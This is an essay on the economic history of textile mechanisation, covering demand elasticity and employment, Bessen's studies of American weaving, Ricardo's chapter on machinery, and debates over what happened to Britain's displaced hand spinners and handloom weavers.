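Whether cheaper cloth saves weaving jobs depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose 100 weavers make 10,000 yards of cloth a week, and a new loom halves the labour in each yard. If wages are the whole cost of the cloth and competition passes on the saving, the price halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 1.5 per cent for each successive 1 per cent cut in price, reaching about 28,300 yards a week once the price has halved. Each weaver now makes 200 yards a week, so the trade needs about 141 weavers.

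With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy only about 14,100 yards, and employment falls by 29 per cent. Buyers also spend 29 per cent less on cloth, which leaves them more money for other goods. Jobs in other trades are therefore most likely to appear when cloth sales rise little as the price falls, and weavers who lose their jobs then have to change trades to benefit.

Wages are only part of the cost of cloth, because a mill also pays for raw cotton, fuel and machinery. If labour makes up 40 per cent of the price, halving the labour per yard cuts the price by only 20 per cent. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5, sales then rise to just under 14,000 yards, but employment still falls by 30 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 3.1 to keep all 100 weavers at work.

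In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen of Boston University uses the simpler case, in which the price of cloth equals the wages paid to make it. Employment is L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the amount of cloth people buy at price p and A is output per unit of labour. The price is p = w/A, where w is the wage. When A rises by 1 per cent, employment changes by ε − 1 per cent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Better machines therefore add jobs if ε is above 1 and remove them if it is below 1.

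The arithmetic above suggests that this formula overstates the benefit of machines, but Bessen, in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, found that it fit American records fairly well. Over the long run, output per hour in cotton textiles moved closely with wages divided by the price of cloth (a correlation of 0.98). The price could hardly have fallen as fast as the labour needed to make cloth unless the other costs were falling too. A trade in which raw materials stayed expensive would be closer to the example with labour at 40 per cent.

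### American cotton weaving

The same research provides the strongest evidence that a trade can mechanise most of its work and still hire more people. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) compares American weavers who made similar coarse cloth in 1802 and 1902. Over that century, weavers went from working one handloom to minding seven or eight power looms. Each made over 25 times as much cloth in an hour, so a yard took about 96 per cent less labour. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the saving as 98 per cent, which would require a fiftyfold gain in hourly output.

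The power loom still needed a weaver to replace the bobbin whenever the yarn ran out, mend broken threads and catch mistakes before they ruined the cloth. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20 per cent of the time.

To find out where the gains came from, Bessen modelled how long each of a weaver's tasks took and how often it came up, using weaving manuals, mill records and measurements on working looms in museums. Inventors improved almost every part of the work. One device, in use from 1825, kept the edges of the cloth from pulling in, and another stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. But by his estimate the major inventions explain only about a doubling in the number of looms each weaver could mind. Rising wages, which gave mills a reason to buy more looms for each worker, explain a further increase of about 12 per cent. Most of the rest came from weavers getting better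 at the job. Bessen (2012) likewise concludes in the published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who needed less time to watch the looms.

Learning on this scale was easier with a settled workforce. Until 1842 the mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, relied mainly on farm girls, mostly literate, who stayed only for a time. That year the mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two, and afterwards they increasingly hired local people, including Irish workers and people who could not read. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that literate workers learned the new technology faster but local workers stayed longer.

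The number of factory weavers rose even as each yard of cloth took less labour to make. In the American cotton industry, output per hour grew nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century and cloth consumption grew a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as many hours of work. But part of the growth in factory jobs was only a move from home to mill. Early in the century farm families made much of their own cloth, and counts of mill workers leave out the hours those families no longer spent on it.

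Employment grew because people had far less cloth than they wanted. Bessen, in *Automation and Jobs*, notes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing. When cloth became cheaper, people bought more clothes, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full, and people bought little more cloth when prices fell further. His estimates of the demand elasticity for cotton cloth fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. By his formula, a 1 per cent gain in output per hour added about 1.1 per cent to employment in 1810 and removed nearly 1 per cent in 1995. Employment did rise and then fall. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

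Bessen describes these elasticities as very rough. He took them from the two ends of a fitted curve that explains how much cloth each person bought by output per hour alone. Americans were also getting richer, so the estimated effect of cheaper cloth may include some of the effect of higher incomes. He argues that price mattered more, because output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 while real income per head rose thirtyfold. An earlier historian of the industry, Robert Zevin, guessed that the elasticity began at about 2.5, close to Bessen's figure. But Zevin thought the main cause of the boom was population growth in the American West, which the looms had not caused.

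The history of pay is less encouraging. In Bessen's account, factory wages stood still for decades, then rose sharply once skills and training became standard across the industry. He thinks workers today face a similar problem. If each firm uses its own version of a new technology, skills learned at one are worth little to another, so employers have no reason to bid for them. Weavers' wages did eventually rise sharply compared with those of other workers, in the late nineteenth century. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, Bessen adds that mechanisation removed some of the weaver's tasks but increased the reward for skill in the ones that remained.

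This history only partly supports the idea that invention repairs its own damage, because the machines arrived decades before the higher pay, which depended on training and on a market for skills. It also concerns the trade rather than the people who lost work to the machines. The new jobs at Lowell went to farm girls and then to local and immigrant workers, and the mills had no particular reason to hire displaced handloom weavers.

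### Side effects and resistance

Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, extends the argument from lost work to other kinds of harm. He accepts that some inventions, including asbestos and lead paint, have probably done more harm than good, but he thinks people can usually correct such mistakes with further technology that diagnoses or fixes the problem. His example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Modern science produced the gases, but it also gave the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland the tools to detect the danger, and drug companies could make lotions to block the extra ultraviolet light.

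CFCs are an awkward example for him. Scientists found the danger, but governments agreed to phase out the gases in a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and chemical firms supplied substitutes as the rules tightened. Mokyr and colleagues mention similar cases, such as the need for new antibiotics against resistant bacteria and for clean energy to replace fuels that emit greenhouse gases. They use these cases to argue that inventors will not run out of problems to solve, which is a more modest claim than saying the solutions will arrive in time.

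If invention repairs harm, people who obstruct invention delay the repair. Mokyr does not think the obstructors are foolish. He grants that although better technology created as many jobs as it destroyed on the whole, the new jobs were never the same as the old ones. Workers lost skills and status, spent time between jobs, and sometimes had to leave their homes. Even so, he regards organised resistance as a small group protecting itself at everyone else's expense.

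Groups that stand to lose from a machine often have an advantage in resisting it. The benefits go mostly to consumers, each of whom gains too little to campaign for it, while the losses can fall on a few people who know one another and have a great deal at stake. These groups usually fight outside the market, through guilds, laws or riots. In 1561, after a Nuremberg coppersmith invented a better lathe, the city council made him promise not to sell it to anyone outside his craft. The handloom weavers, by contrast, failed to slow down the power loom, though Mokyr thinks it threatened them as seriously as any machine ever threatened a group of workers.

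The fight over new technology takes place outside the market, so its outcome depends heavily on the government. Mokyr argues that Britain led the Industrial Revolution partly because its government consistently sided with innovators, as Parliament did when it repealed the old ban on gig mills. French inventors had less protection. Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented an early sewing machine, met the same sort of hostility as the metalware maker Sauvade had a generation or two earlier, and the sewing machine flourished in America instead. Mokyr suspects that resistance also helped end Britain's lead after 1850, when trade unions obstructed new techniques and schools taught a distaste for industry. He admits that this is hard to measure and that calling resistance the main cause would be an exaggeration.

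Mokyr gives good reasons to think that resistance makes a country poorer in the long run, but they do not show that displaced workers would have been better off if the machines had come faster. Steuart thought that a machine did harm when it was introduced suddenly. If he was right, slowing its introduction could spare a generation of workers some hardship, though it would delay cheaper cloth for everyone else.

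### What the view predicts about jobs, pay and timing

If this view is right, total employment should keep up with the population, except in slumps, while particular trades shrink. A mechanised trade should add workers while people still want much more of its product, and shed them later. Other new jobs should appear in the stages of production that machines have not reached, and then in industries that did not exist before. An old trade should shrink largely because young people stop entering it, while older workers stay until they retire or die.

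Pay in the old trade should fall, and pay in the mills should hold steady or rise. Over time, competition between employers for labour should make wages in general catch up with output per worker, with or without unions. This may be slow, and Mokyr and colleagues concede that by many estimates it took longer than an average working lifetime during the Industrial Revolution. They also note that displaced workers had little help from government, and they favour more help for workers in later transitions.

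The predictions about timing are the easiest to test against the view that institutions repaired the harm. If invention repaired it, the worst of the harm to the weavers should have ended within about a generation, and pay should have started to rise when demand for labour recovered, even if Parliament had not yet changed any laws. Gains that came first to workers with strong unions, or only after reforms, would count against this view, as would evidence that the weavers' children could not get into the new trades.

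## The case that institutions repair the harm

For most of his career David Ricardo believed, much as Say did, that machinery was good for workers too. In 1815 he mentioned in passing that better machines tended to raise real wages. Two years later the pamphleteer John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports him telling the Commons in December 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He argued that a manufacturer who was making too much cotton cloth would move his time and money to something else.

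By March 1821 Ricardo had changed his mind about machinery. Piero Sraffa, the economist who edited his papers, traced the change in an introduction now online as Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. Early in 1820 Ricardo was still correcting the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch for writing that a machine's first effect is to lower wages. At a dinner in Ricardo's house at about that time, a guest named Mallet disputed that machinery was an unmixed benefit. Ricardo disagreed, but later told Mallet that the objection had led him to reconsider. That autumn, in notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, Ricardo wondered what would happen if horses did almost all the work of men, and suggested that the demand for labour would fall even if output rose. McCulloch, meanwhile, had adopted Ricardo's old opinion and defended it in print in March 1821, just as Ricardo was dropping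 it. McCulloch complained bitterly, and Ricardo answered that his new conclusions were as demonstrable as the truths of geometry.

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that Ricardo was responding to events in textiles, which is plausible, since he sat on the Commons committee on the poor laws from 1819. But they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind about machinery. Sraffa's evidence mostly concerns an argument among economists, and Ricardo's published example was about a farmer.

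### A capital of £20,000

In 1821 Ricardo explained his new opinion in "On Machinery", a chapter he wrote for the third edition of his book *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He thought he had been wrong to assume that when a country's net income rises, its gross income rises too. Net income is the rent and profit that landlords and capitalists receive. Gross income is everything the country produces, including the food and goods that support its workers.

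He imagined a capitalist who farms and also makes the necessaries his workers buy. The man has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessaries, from which he pays wages. Over a year the workers produce £15,000 of food and necessaries. He consumes £2,000 as his profit, 10 per cent of his capital, and has £13,000 left to pay the next year's wages.

One year he sets half the men to build a machine and keeps the other half at their usual work. They produce £7,500 of food and a machine worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, since his buildings, machine and food together come to £22,000, which is his capital plus the usual profit. But he cannot pay wages with a machine, and after he takes out his £2,000 profit, only £5,500 of food remains for wages.

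| | Ordinary year | Year he builds the machine | Following years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages he pays | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| His profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for the next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

In Ricardo's example, workers who together earned £7,500 a year lose their jobs. The remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the capitalist's stock and pay his profit. If they do, Ricardo asked, why should the capitalist care whether gross income is £3,000 or £15,000?

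On these figures he has no reason to build the machine either, because he makes £2,000 with or without it. Ricardo's general answer was that the first person to use a machine makes extra profit until competition brings the price down. After that he earns the same money as before, but it buys more. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found one set of unstated assumptions that would make the exact figures work, in which the economy is not growing and the machine is useful only on land of middling quality. A farmer installs the machine because he expects extra profit from it. The landlords then raise the rent by the amount of the gain, and profit returns to the 10 per cent that farmers earn on the poorest land. These are strong assumptions, but Freni and Salvadori do not think this makes such losses rare.

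### The limits Ricardo set

Ricardo thought the lost jobs could come back. Cheaper goods would let capitalists and landlords live as well as before on less money, save the difference, and use part of it to hire people. He expected these yearly savings to soon exceed the income that the machine had destroyed. He thought every class would gain from the start if a machine raised output so much that the supply of food and other necessities never fell.

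How the rich spent their money also mattered to workers. Ricardo thought that a landlord who kept many servants gave more employment than one who bought carriages and fine clothes. Freni and Salvadori calculated that if the machine in the example raised rents by at least £8,250 a year, and the landlords spent all the extra rent on handmade luxuries, the luxury trade would hire as many people as the farm had let go. If making the luxuries also required machinery, employment could still end up lower.

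Ricardo added that he had supposed a sudden invention only to make the principle clear. In practice, he thought, inventions spread gradually and mostly absorb new savings instead of money that already pays wages. He did not want the state to discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

The chapter has so many qualifications that readers could take it either way. Hollander (2019) notes in *Retrospectives* that Malthus and McCulloch read it as support for workers who opposed machinery, while John Stuart Mill and, much later, John Hicks read it as the answer to those workers.

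Ricardo still opposed any restriction on machinery. In May 1823 the handloom weavers of Stockport petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and complained about new machinery. According to Hansard, Ricardo told the House that machinery harmed the working classes generally, rather than the people in one particular trade, because it threw more workers onto the market and so reduced the demand for labour. But he opposed a law against it because foreign rivals would go on using machines and undersell British goods. He told the weavers that the remedy was in their own hands and advised prudence, by which he meant having fewer children. The modern institutional case draws on Ricardo's account of the harm but adopts very little of his remedy.

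The diagnosis also has a weak point when applied to textiles. Ricardo thought that a cotton manufacturer who mechanised would make less cloth, because he would need less of it to exchange for his workers' food. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior countered that output of cotton cloth for the home market had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, just as the power loom came into use.

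One of Ricardo's cases survives this objection. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would give him a bigger crop. If he switches, output rises, but up to fifty men are left without work unless the extra income is enough to employ them elsewhere.

### What one more worker adds

The handloom weavers were in much the same position as the men in Ricardo's last case, since their pay collapsed while the country made more and more cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson explain how this can happen by distinguishing the average productivity of labour from its marginal productivity, which people often confuse. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the extra output an employer gets by hiring one more worker, and it determines how many people he hires and how much he will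 pay them.

Suppose ten handloom weavers each make 100 yards a week, and an eleventh would add another 100. Average and marginal productivity are both 100 yards. Their employer then installs power looms that make 5,000 yards a week with five minders. Average productivity rises to 1,000 yards, but a sixth minder might add only 20, by reaching broken threads a little sooner. The owner has little reason to hire a sixth minder, or to raise anyone's pay to find one.

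In the formula that economists most often use for production, known as Cobb–Douglas, the two measures always move together. If Y is output, L the number of workers and s the share of output that goes to labour, an employer in a competitive market pays a wage of

w = s × Y/L.

If s, the share of output paid as wages, stays the same, a 10 per cent rise in output per worker raises the wage by 10 per cent. Automation lowers s, because machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. If output per worker rises from £100 to £120 a year while s falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the wage falls from £60 to £54, even though the country is richer and nobody has cheated the workers.

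Extra hiring can help wages recover, as when cheap yarn created weaving jobs, but it does not usually restore labour's share of income. New tasks raise both that share and the demand for workers. Technology that creates work for people in this way is the first of Acemoglu and Johnson's two conditions for shared gains.

Their other condition is that workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Marginal productivity limits what an employer can afford to pay, but he may pay less if his workers cannot easily refuse. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and the law gave workers no right to bargain collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that mill owners agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local mill, and that the government did not enforce the laws against combinations when employers broke them. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative writes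 in its May 2026 summary of this research, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, that workers are unlikely to gain without such power even when new tasks appear.

The argument about power depends on employers having kept money they could have paid in wages. Acemoglu and Johnson say successful entrepreneurs made huge profits, but they note that no complete series of profit figures exists. Cotton was a very competitive trade, so much of the cost savings must have gone to the people who bought the cloth. Many of them were abroad, since cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16.

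Acemoglu and Johnson place the steepest fall in weavers' pay before 1820, earlier than Allen does. In 1820 Britain had 14,150 power looms and about 240,000 handloom weavers, so the machines can have taken only a small part of the weavers' work by then. The trade was easy to learn and overcrowded, and no law or agreement set minimum piece rates. If those were the main causes of the early fall in pay, it is better evidence that bargaining power matters than that automation does harm.

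### Losses that wages do not measure

Economists on both sides of this argument count wages, jobs and goods. Edward Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, thought these measures left out much of what the weavers lost. His chapter on living standards has separate parts on goods, homes, life and childhood. Palmer (1994) recalls in *Homage to Edward Thompson, Part II* that Thompson wanted to rescue the Luddite cropper and the "obsolete" handloom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity".

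Acemoglu and Johnson draw on Thompson's account of the family loom-shop. Small children wound bobbins, older ones watched the cloth for faults, adolescents worked a second or third loom, and the wife wove between her other jobs. Meals might be poor, but the family ate together when it chose to, and people could talk and sing as they worked. In the power-loom shed, the owner set the hours and the pace. Working there also lowered a weaver's standing, because people remembered factories as a kind of workhouse for pauper children, and a man who had organised his own work was now called a "hand". Thompson believed weavers kept out of the sheds until poverty left them no choice.

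Eric Hobsbawm used pay as evidence for a similar point. Tens of thousands of people kept weaving at home for starvation wages when factory workers earned more, and he took this as a sign of how intolerable they found the factory. His inference is only partly sound, because until the 1820s the factories were not growing fast enough to take many weavers, and the owners of power-loom sheds preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and found easier to control. Some of the men who stayed at their looms were choosing independence, but others could not get factory work.

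Cottage life also had its hardships. Families worked together partly because they could not live on one member's earnings, and a daughter with her own wages from the mill may have missed the loom-shop less than her father did. Even so, Thompson's point damages any argument that rests on real wages alone, because a weaver's son could earn more than his father had and still lose something he would have paid a good deal to keep. The figures for food and clothing also leave out living conditions in the towns, such as the 33 privies that served 7,095 people in parts of Manchester.

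Cheaper cloth and new industries do little about losses like these. Institutions could at most make factory life easier to bear. Laws and unions can limit hours, and a town council can build sewers, but no institution gave the weavers back their loom-shops.

### Sharing the gains, relief and steering

People who credit institutions with repairing the harm may mean unions and votes, poor relief, or public influence over which machines get built. Evidence that one of these repaired the harm doesn't show that the others did.

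Workers with bargaining power can take as wages part of the gain that would otherwise go to profits or lower prices, but only if their own jobs still produce a gain. A union of power-loom weavers could hope for a share of what the looms saved, but a handloom weavers' union had much less to bargain with once the mills sold the same cloth for less. George Philips, a cotton manufacturer and MP, made a related argument against the Stockport weavers in 1823, warning that a minimum wage would leave them with no work at all for part of the year. Philips had an interest in low wages, but the risk was real, since nobody could compel a merchant to put out yarn in a slack season.

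Displaced workers can receive relief even if their trade has no future. A Mr Attwood, the MP who presented the Stockport petition, disagreed with the weavers about machinery and the minimum wage, but he thought their request for compensation raised a serious question. He thought it was no answer to tell them that machines benefited the community at large, which they had never denied. If the community gains more than the weavers lose, it can afford to compensate them and still be better off. Ricardo, by contrast, thought the existing poor laws discouraged forethought.

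Relief may also protect invention itself. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that people who expect to lose from new machines and get nothing in return will try to stop them, and that through most of history rulers who feared unrest took their side. Caprettini and Voth similarly warn in a post for LSE that a society can enjoy the gains from technology only if it holds together under the strain. The Swing riots show that the danger is real, but it is less clear that relief removes it. England already had a poor law in 1830, and the labourers rioted anyway. The government had also shown in 1812 that it could protect mills with soldiers and hangings while giving the weavers nothing. Relief is a more humane way to protect the machines, but Britain industrialised without giving weavers much of it.

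The boldest institutional claim is that the public can influence which machines inventors make. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the science of the time did not require inventors to replace workers or factory owners to impose such long hours. Inventors respond to prices and to the power of the people their machines affect. In an early example from spinning, the jenny multiplied the work of a spinner's hands, and a family could own one, while the water frame replaced her skill and needed a mill. In 1780 a parliamentary committee reported cotton spinners' complaint that the poor had the jennies and the rich had the patent machines. But jenny spinning soon moved into workshops, which shows that a machine that suits workers does not protect them if someone else ends up owning it.

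Some politicians considered steering technology at the time. During a debate on a petition from the Manchester cotton weavers, reported in Hansard, an MP named Maxwell said he had once favoured a tax on the machines that competed most directly with human labour, but had come to doubt the idea and now preferred to cut workers' taxes. Wage rules could also strongly affect the use of machinery. In the silk-weaving district of Spitalfields in London, magistrates ordered employers to pay the same rate for cloth whether people wove it by machine or by hand, which removed the saving from a new loom. According to an employers' petition in Hansard's *Spitalfields Silk Manufacture Acts*, this kept improved machinery out altogether, though the employers wanted to get rid of the rules and so had reason to exaggerate. They also complained that other parts of the country were free of the rules, the same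 difficulty that the West Country clothiers had met with Yorkshire.

Blocking a machine is much easier than encouraging a better one. Anyone trying to steer invention well in 1800 would have had to guess which machines would create work and which would only replace workers. Acemoglu and Johnson do not name a loom that inventors could have built in 1800 and would have served the weavers better. Their claim about how owners ran the factories is easier to accept, because an owner could shorten the working day without a new invention.

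### Where the two views part

Acemoglu and Johnson also credit later inventions. They argue that from about 1850 the railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, that American methods based on standard parts gave unskilled people technical jobs, and that factories hired more people to design, repair and keep records. Over the same period more men gained the vote and unions gained the right to negotiate. Mokyr and colleagues want governments to do more for displaced workers than Britain did. The disagreement is mainly about whether invention alone would eventually have raised wages, through competition for labour, without any change in workers' power.

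New work and new rights arrived at about the same time, so a rise in average British wages after 1850 fits both views. Comparisons between similar workers are more useful. One such comparison is between two weaving towns with the same looms and customers, only one of which has a wage list. If bargaining power matters, pay should stay higher in the town with the list. If competition is enough, mill owners in the other town should have to match that pay or lose their weavers. Working hours offer a similar test. On Thompson's view, they should fall when laws or unions force them down, and higher pay alone should not be enough to shorten them.

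If relief helped, parishes that gave more to people without work should have had fewer ruined families and less violence against machines. If institutions can steer invention, inventors should have turned to other problems where law or custom made replacing workers unprofitable.

The institutional view would be hard to defend if pay rose just as early and as fast for farm labourers, servants and other workers who had neither unions nor votes, or if it rose in the cotton mills well before workers there had any new rights. In Acemoglu and Johnson's version, higher pay requires demand for labour as well as worker power, so organisation alone should have done little for handloom weavers once power looms were widespread, however strong their union was.

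## What happened to the hand spinners and the handloom weavers

Hand spinning was the largest trade that machines took over, so it is the hardest case for the view that displaced workers found other work. Schneider (*Past & Present*, 2026) estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, were spinning by hand around 1770. They were nearly all women, with some children. In the 1851 census, factory spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find other work.

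The loss was so large because the machines saved so much labour. According to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson cite, hand spinners in the early 1700s took more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. Crompton's mule cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. The trade would then have had to sell more than 160 times as much yarn to provide the same hours of work. Humphries and Schneider judge that demand grew far too little in the short run to prevent widespread unemployment.

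### Three surveys of women's work

Because there were no national unemployment figures, Schneider searched more than 200 written sources for statements about what work, if any, women in a particular place could get. Three surveys cover enough places to show change over time.

Arthur Young, a writer on farming, published accounts of three journeys around England in about 1770. He and his correspondents found work for women widely available and reported spinning in more than half of the places they described. Frederick Eden's 1797 study of the poor covers fewer places, and only a handful of them had little or only seasonal work for women. The Poor Law Commission later surveyed parishes for its 1834 report. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent said there was little or irregular work for women, and 19 per cent (some of them the same parishes) said work was seasonal. Another 14 per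 cent had no work for women. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

Schneider also compared the places Young described with the same places in the 1834 returns. Around 1770 all had work for women, only one reported that it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By 1834 none reported any spinning. Half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work.

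This is good evidence that women's work had become scarce, but it cannot show how many women were unemployed, because nobody counted them. Only a minority of parishes replied in 1834, and the women concerned did not fill in the forms. The cause of the scarcity is also partly uncertain. Humphries and Schneider note that arable farms were hiring fewer women and children in the same decades, so a village might have had little work for women in 1834 even if spinning had survived. The percentages for the matched places mix the two causes, because they include places where Young had not mentioned spinning. The parishes' unprompted remarks about spinning help identify the cause, since they show what local people thought had gone wrong.

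Eden's survey is harder to explain, because by 1797 the spinning mills had been running for a quarter of a century. One reason is that the mills had started with cotton, and hand spinners of wool and flax kept their work for longer. Another is that spinners' pay fell before the work disappeared, which a survey of whether women had work would have missed. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that spinners' pay in the eastern counties had fallen to 4 pence a day, from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier. Humphries and Schneider doubt that many spinners had ever earned 8 pence, but their figures, adjusted for prices, also show a decline. In the 1750s their average spinner could buy a modest, respectable living for one adult with a fifth to spare, but in the 1790s she could buy only 85 per cent of it.

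### Did weaving absorb the spinners?

The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond gave a much more cheerful account of the same events in 1919. They wrote that workers made no more attempts to stop spinning machinery after riots in 1779. They thought this was because whenever a machine displaced labour, "it was soon absorbed by an expansion of trade", with weaving taking anyone whom spinning no longer needed. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this account and describe the spinners' experience as relatively positive. They contrast it with the later fate of the weavers, for whom they find little compensation elsewhere in the economy.

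Even as a statement about riots, the Hammonds' claim holds only for the cotton districts they were describing, since crowds attacked spinning machines in Somerset in 1781 and in Leicester in 1787. A bigger problem is that weaving may not have grown enough to employ the displaced spinners. According to the economic historian Joyce Burnette, one handloom weaver could need the yarn of as many as ten spinners. If machines replaced all ten, weaving could employ them only by growing elevenfold. Cotton handloom weaving was the fastest-growing trade in Britain, but it grew only about six and a half times, from about 37,000 weavers in 1780 to a peak of 240,000 in 1820.

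That rise created some 203,000 jobs, and by 1820 the spinning mills employed another 115,000 people. If former spinners had taken all 318,000 jobs, more than half of the 700,000 would still have had no work. But many spinners had worked only part of the time. Allen assumes that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of a full year, so 700,000 spinners would have done the work of 280,000 full-time people. The new cotton jobs would then have replaced all the lost hours, which makes the Hammonds' claim more plausible. Humphries and Schneider, however, estimate that Britain's wool, flax and cotton would have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750, which exceeds the number of new jobs.

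Whichever estimate is right, the new jobs took forty years to appear, and they were in the wrong places for most spinners. Humphries and Schneider describe a mismatch of numbers, locations, skills and families. Hand spinners lived all over the country, while the first mills stood beside fast rivers in places such as the Peak District. Mill owners mostly hired women and children, so a farm labourer's family could follow the work only if he gave up his job. Some owners found it so hard to recruit families that they took on pauper apprentices, orphans whom parishes sent to them. Later, steam allowed mills to move into towns, and as use of the mule grew, many of the best spinning jobs went to men.

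The people who could move into mill work were mostly young and unmarried, or lived close to a mill. In an account reprinted by Fordham University, a visitor to a wool-spinning mill in 1794 watched about twenty girls at machines and guessed that each did the work of at least a hundred hand wheels. The master told him that many parents objected to sending their daughters, but others were so poor and short of work that he easily found workers. Factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice what hand spinners had earned over the century, but girls in the mills lost control of their hours and often worked in unhealthy conditions.

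The effect therefore varied greatly between families. A hand spinner on 3 or 4 pence a day earned about 20 pence in a six-day week. If she was married to a Lancashire weaver, the cheap yarn that ended her work raised his pay by far more than that. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk lost the same 20 pence, and her family gained nothing in return. *The Industrial Revolution* describes the failure of spinning as a more serious evil than the weavers' distress because it affected so many more places.

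The Cotswolds had some of the worst losses. The blanket makers of Witney in Oxfordshire bought yarn from villages across the hills, and *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018) estimates that they needed about 16,800 spinners. When Cobbett rode through one of these villages in the 1820s, he found the work "all now gone", and women and girls whom political economists called surplus population. Humphries and Schneider write that many rural areas deindustrialised.

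### The quarrel over spinners' pay

How much the spinners lost depends on what they had earned, which economic historians dispute because it bears on why Britain invented spinning machines. Allen believes it did so because British labour was expensive. If spinners were well paid, even a machine that worked badly was worth the money because it saved their labour. Humphries and Schneider tested this with more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings, mostly from account books, parishes and merchants. They found that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day and that their pay did not jump before Hargreaves built the jenny.

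Allen replied that these records do not show how many hours the women worked, so they cannot show whether an hour of spinning was cheap or expensive. He had assumed that a "sturdy, hardworking" woman could spin a pound of yarn and earn 8 pence in a full day, and that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time. That gives average earnings of 3.2 pence a day, close to what Humphries and Schneider found. He also objected that much of their evidence on output came from spinning schools and poor relief schemes, where people were either learning to spin or too unproductive to support themselves.

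Humphries and Schneider had tried to work out how many hours spinners worked by comparing single and married women. Eden had written that a single woman working full time could spin 6 pounds a week and a married woman only 2.5. In their records the gap was only 25 per cent, which they took to mean that most spinners, married or not, worked full time. Allen pointed out that it could equally mean most worked part time. In their rejoinder, *Losing the thread*, Humphries and Schneider (2020) answered his figure of 8 pence by arguing that nobody knows how many spinners counted as sturdy or hardworking, and that what real spinners earned is what would have motivated anyone to build a machine.

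Piece rates avoid the problem of hours. Merchants paid spinners by the pound, so a merchant's saving from a machine depended on the rate per pound, however long the spinner took. Humphries and Schneider found that piece rates rose slightly in money terms but fell slowly relative to prices, including in the years up to 1770. This counts against the idea that spinning had become unusually expensive just before the inventions. The evidence is not decisive, because the records rarely give the fineness of the yarn, and a shift towards coarser yarn would look like a fall in the rate.

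The two sides agree about the spinners' fate. Allen accepts that spinners earned very little and calls their job losses the first example of mass technological unemployment. He also blames the loss of their earnings for much of the rural poverty of the late eighteenth century, which people at the time often blamed on large families.

### The weavers' good years and what followed

Cheap machine-spun yarn went to handloom weavers, most of them men, who did very well for about twenty years. When Young visited Manchester in 1768, a weaver there earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers' earnings were on average 93 per cent higher than they would have been at that ratio. His estimates of the number of weavers, and of the power looms that replaced them, are as follows.

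| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers in cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | none | none | 37,000 |
| 1792 | almost none | very few | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 249,627 | 43,000 |
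| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The early figures for weavers are calculated from the amount of yarn in the country, and part of the jump in the share of cloth woven by power between 1832 and 1835 probably comes from a change in Allen's method. Other sources put the number of weavers in the early 1830s as high as 250,000. Even so, it is clear that the number of weavers rose until 1820, barely fell for the next twelve years, and then collapsed.

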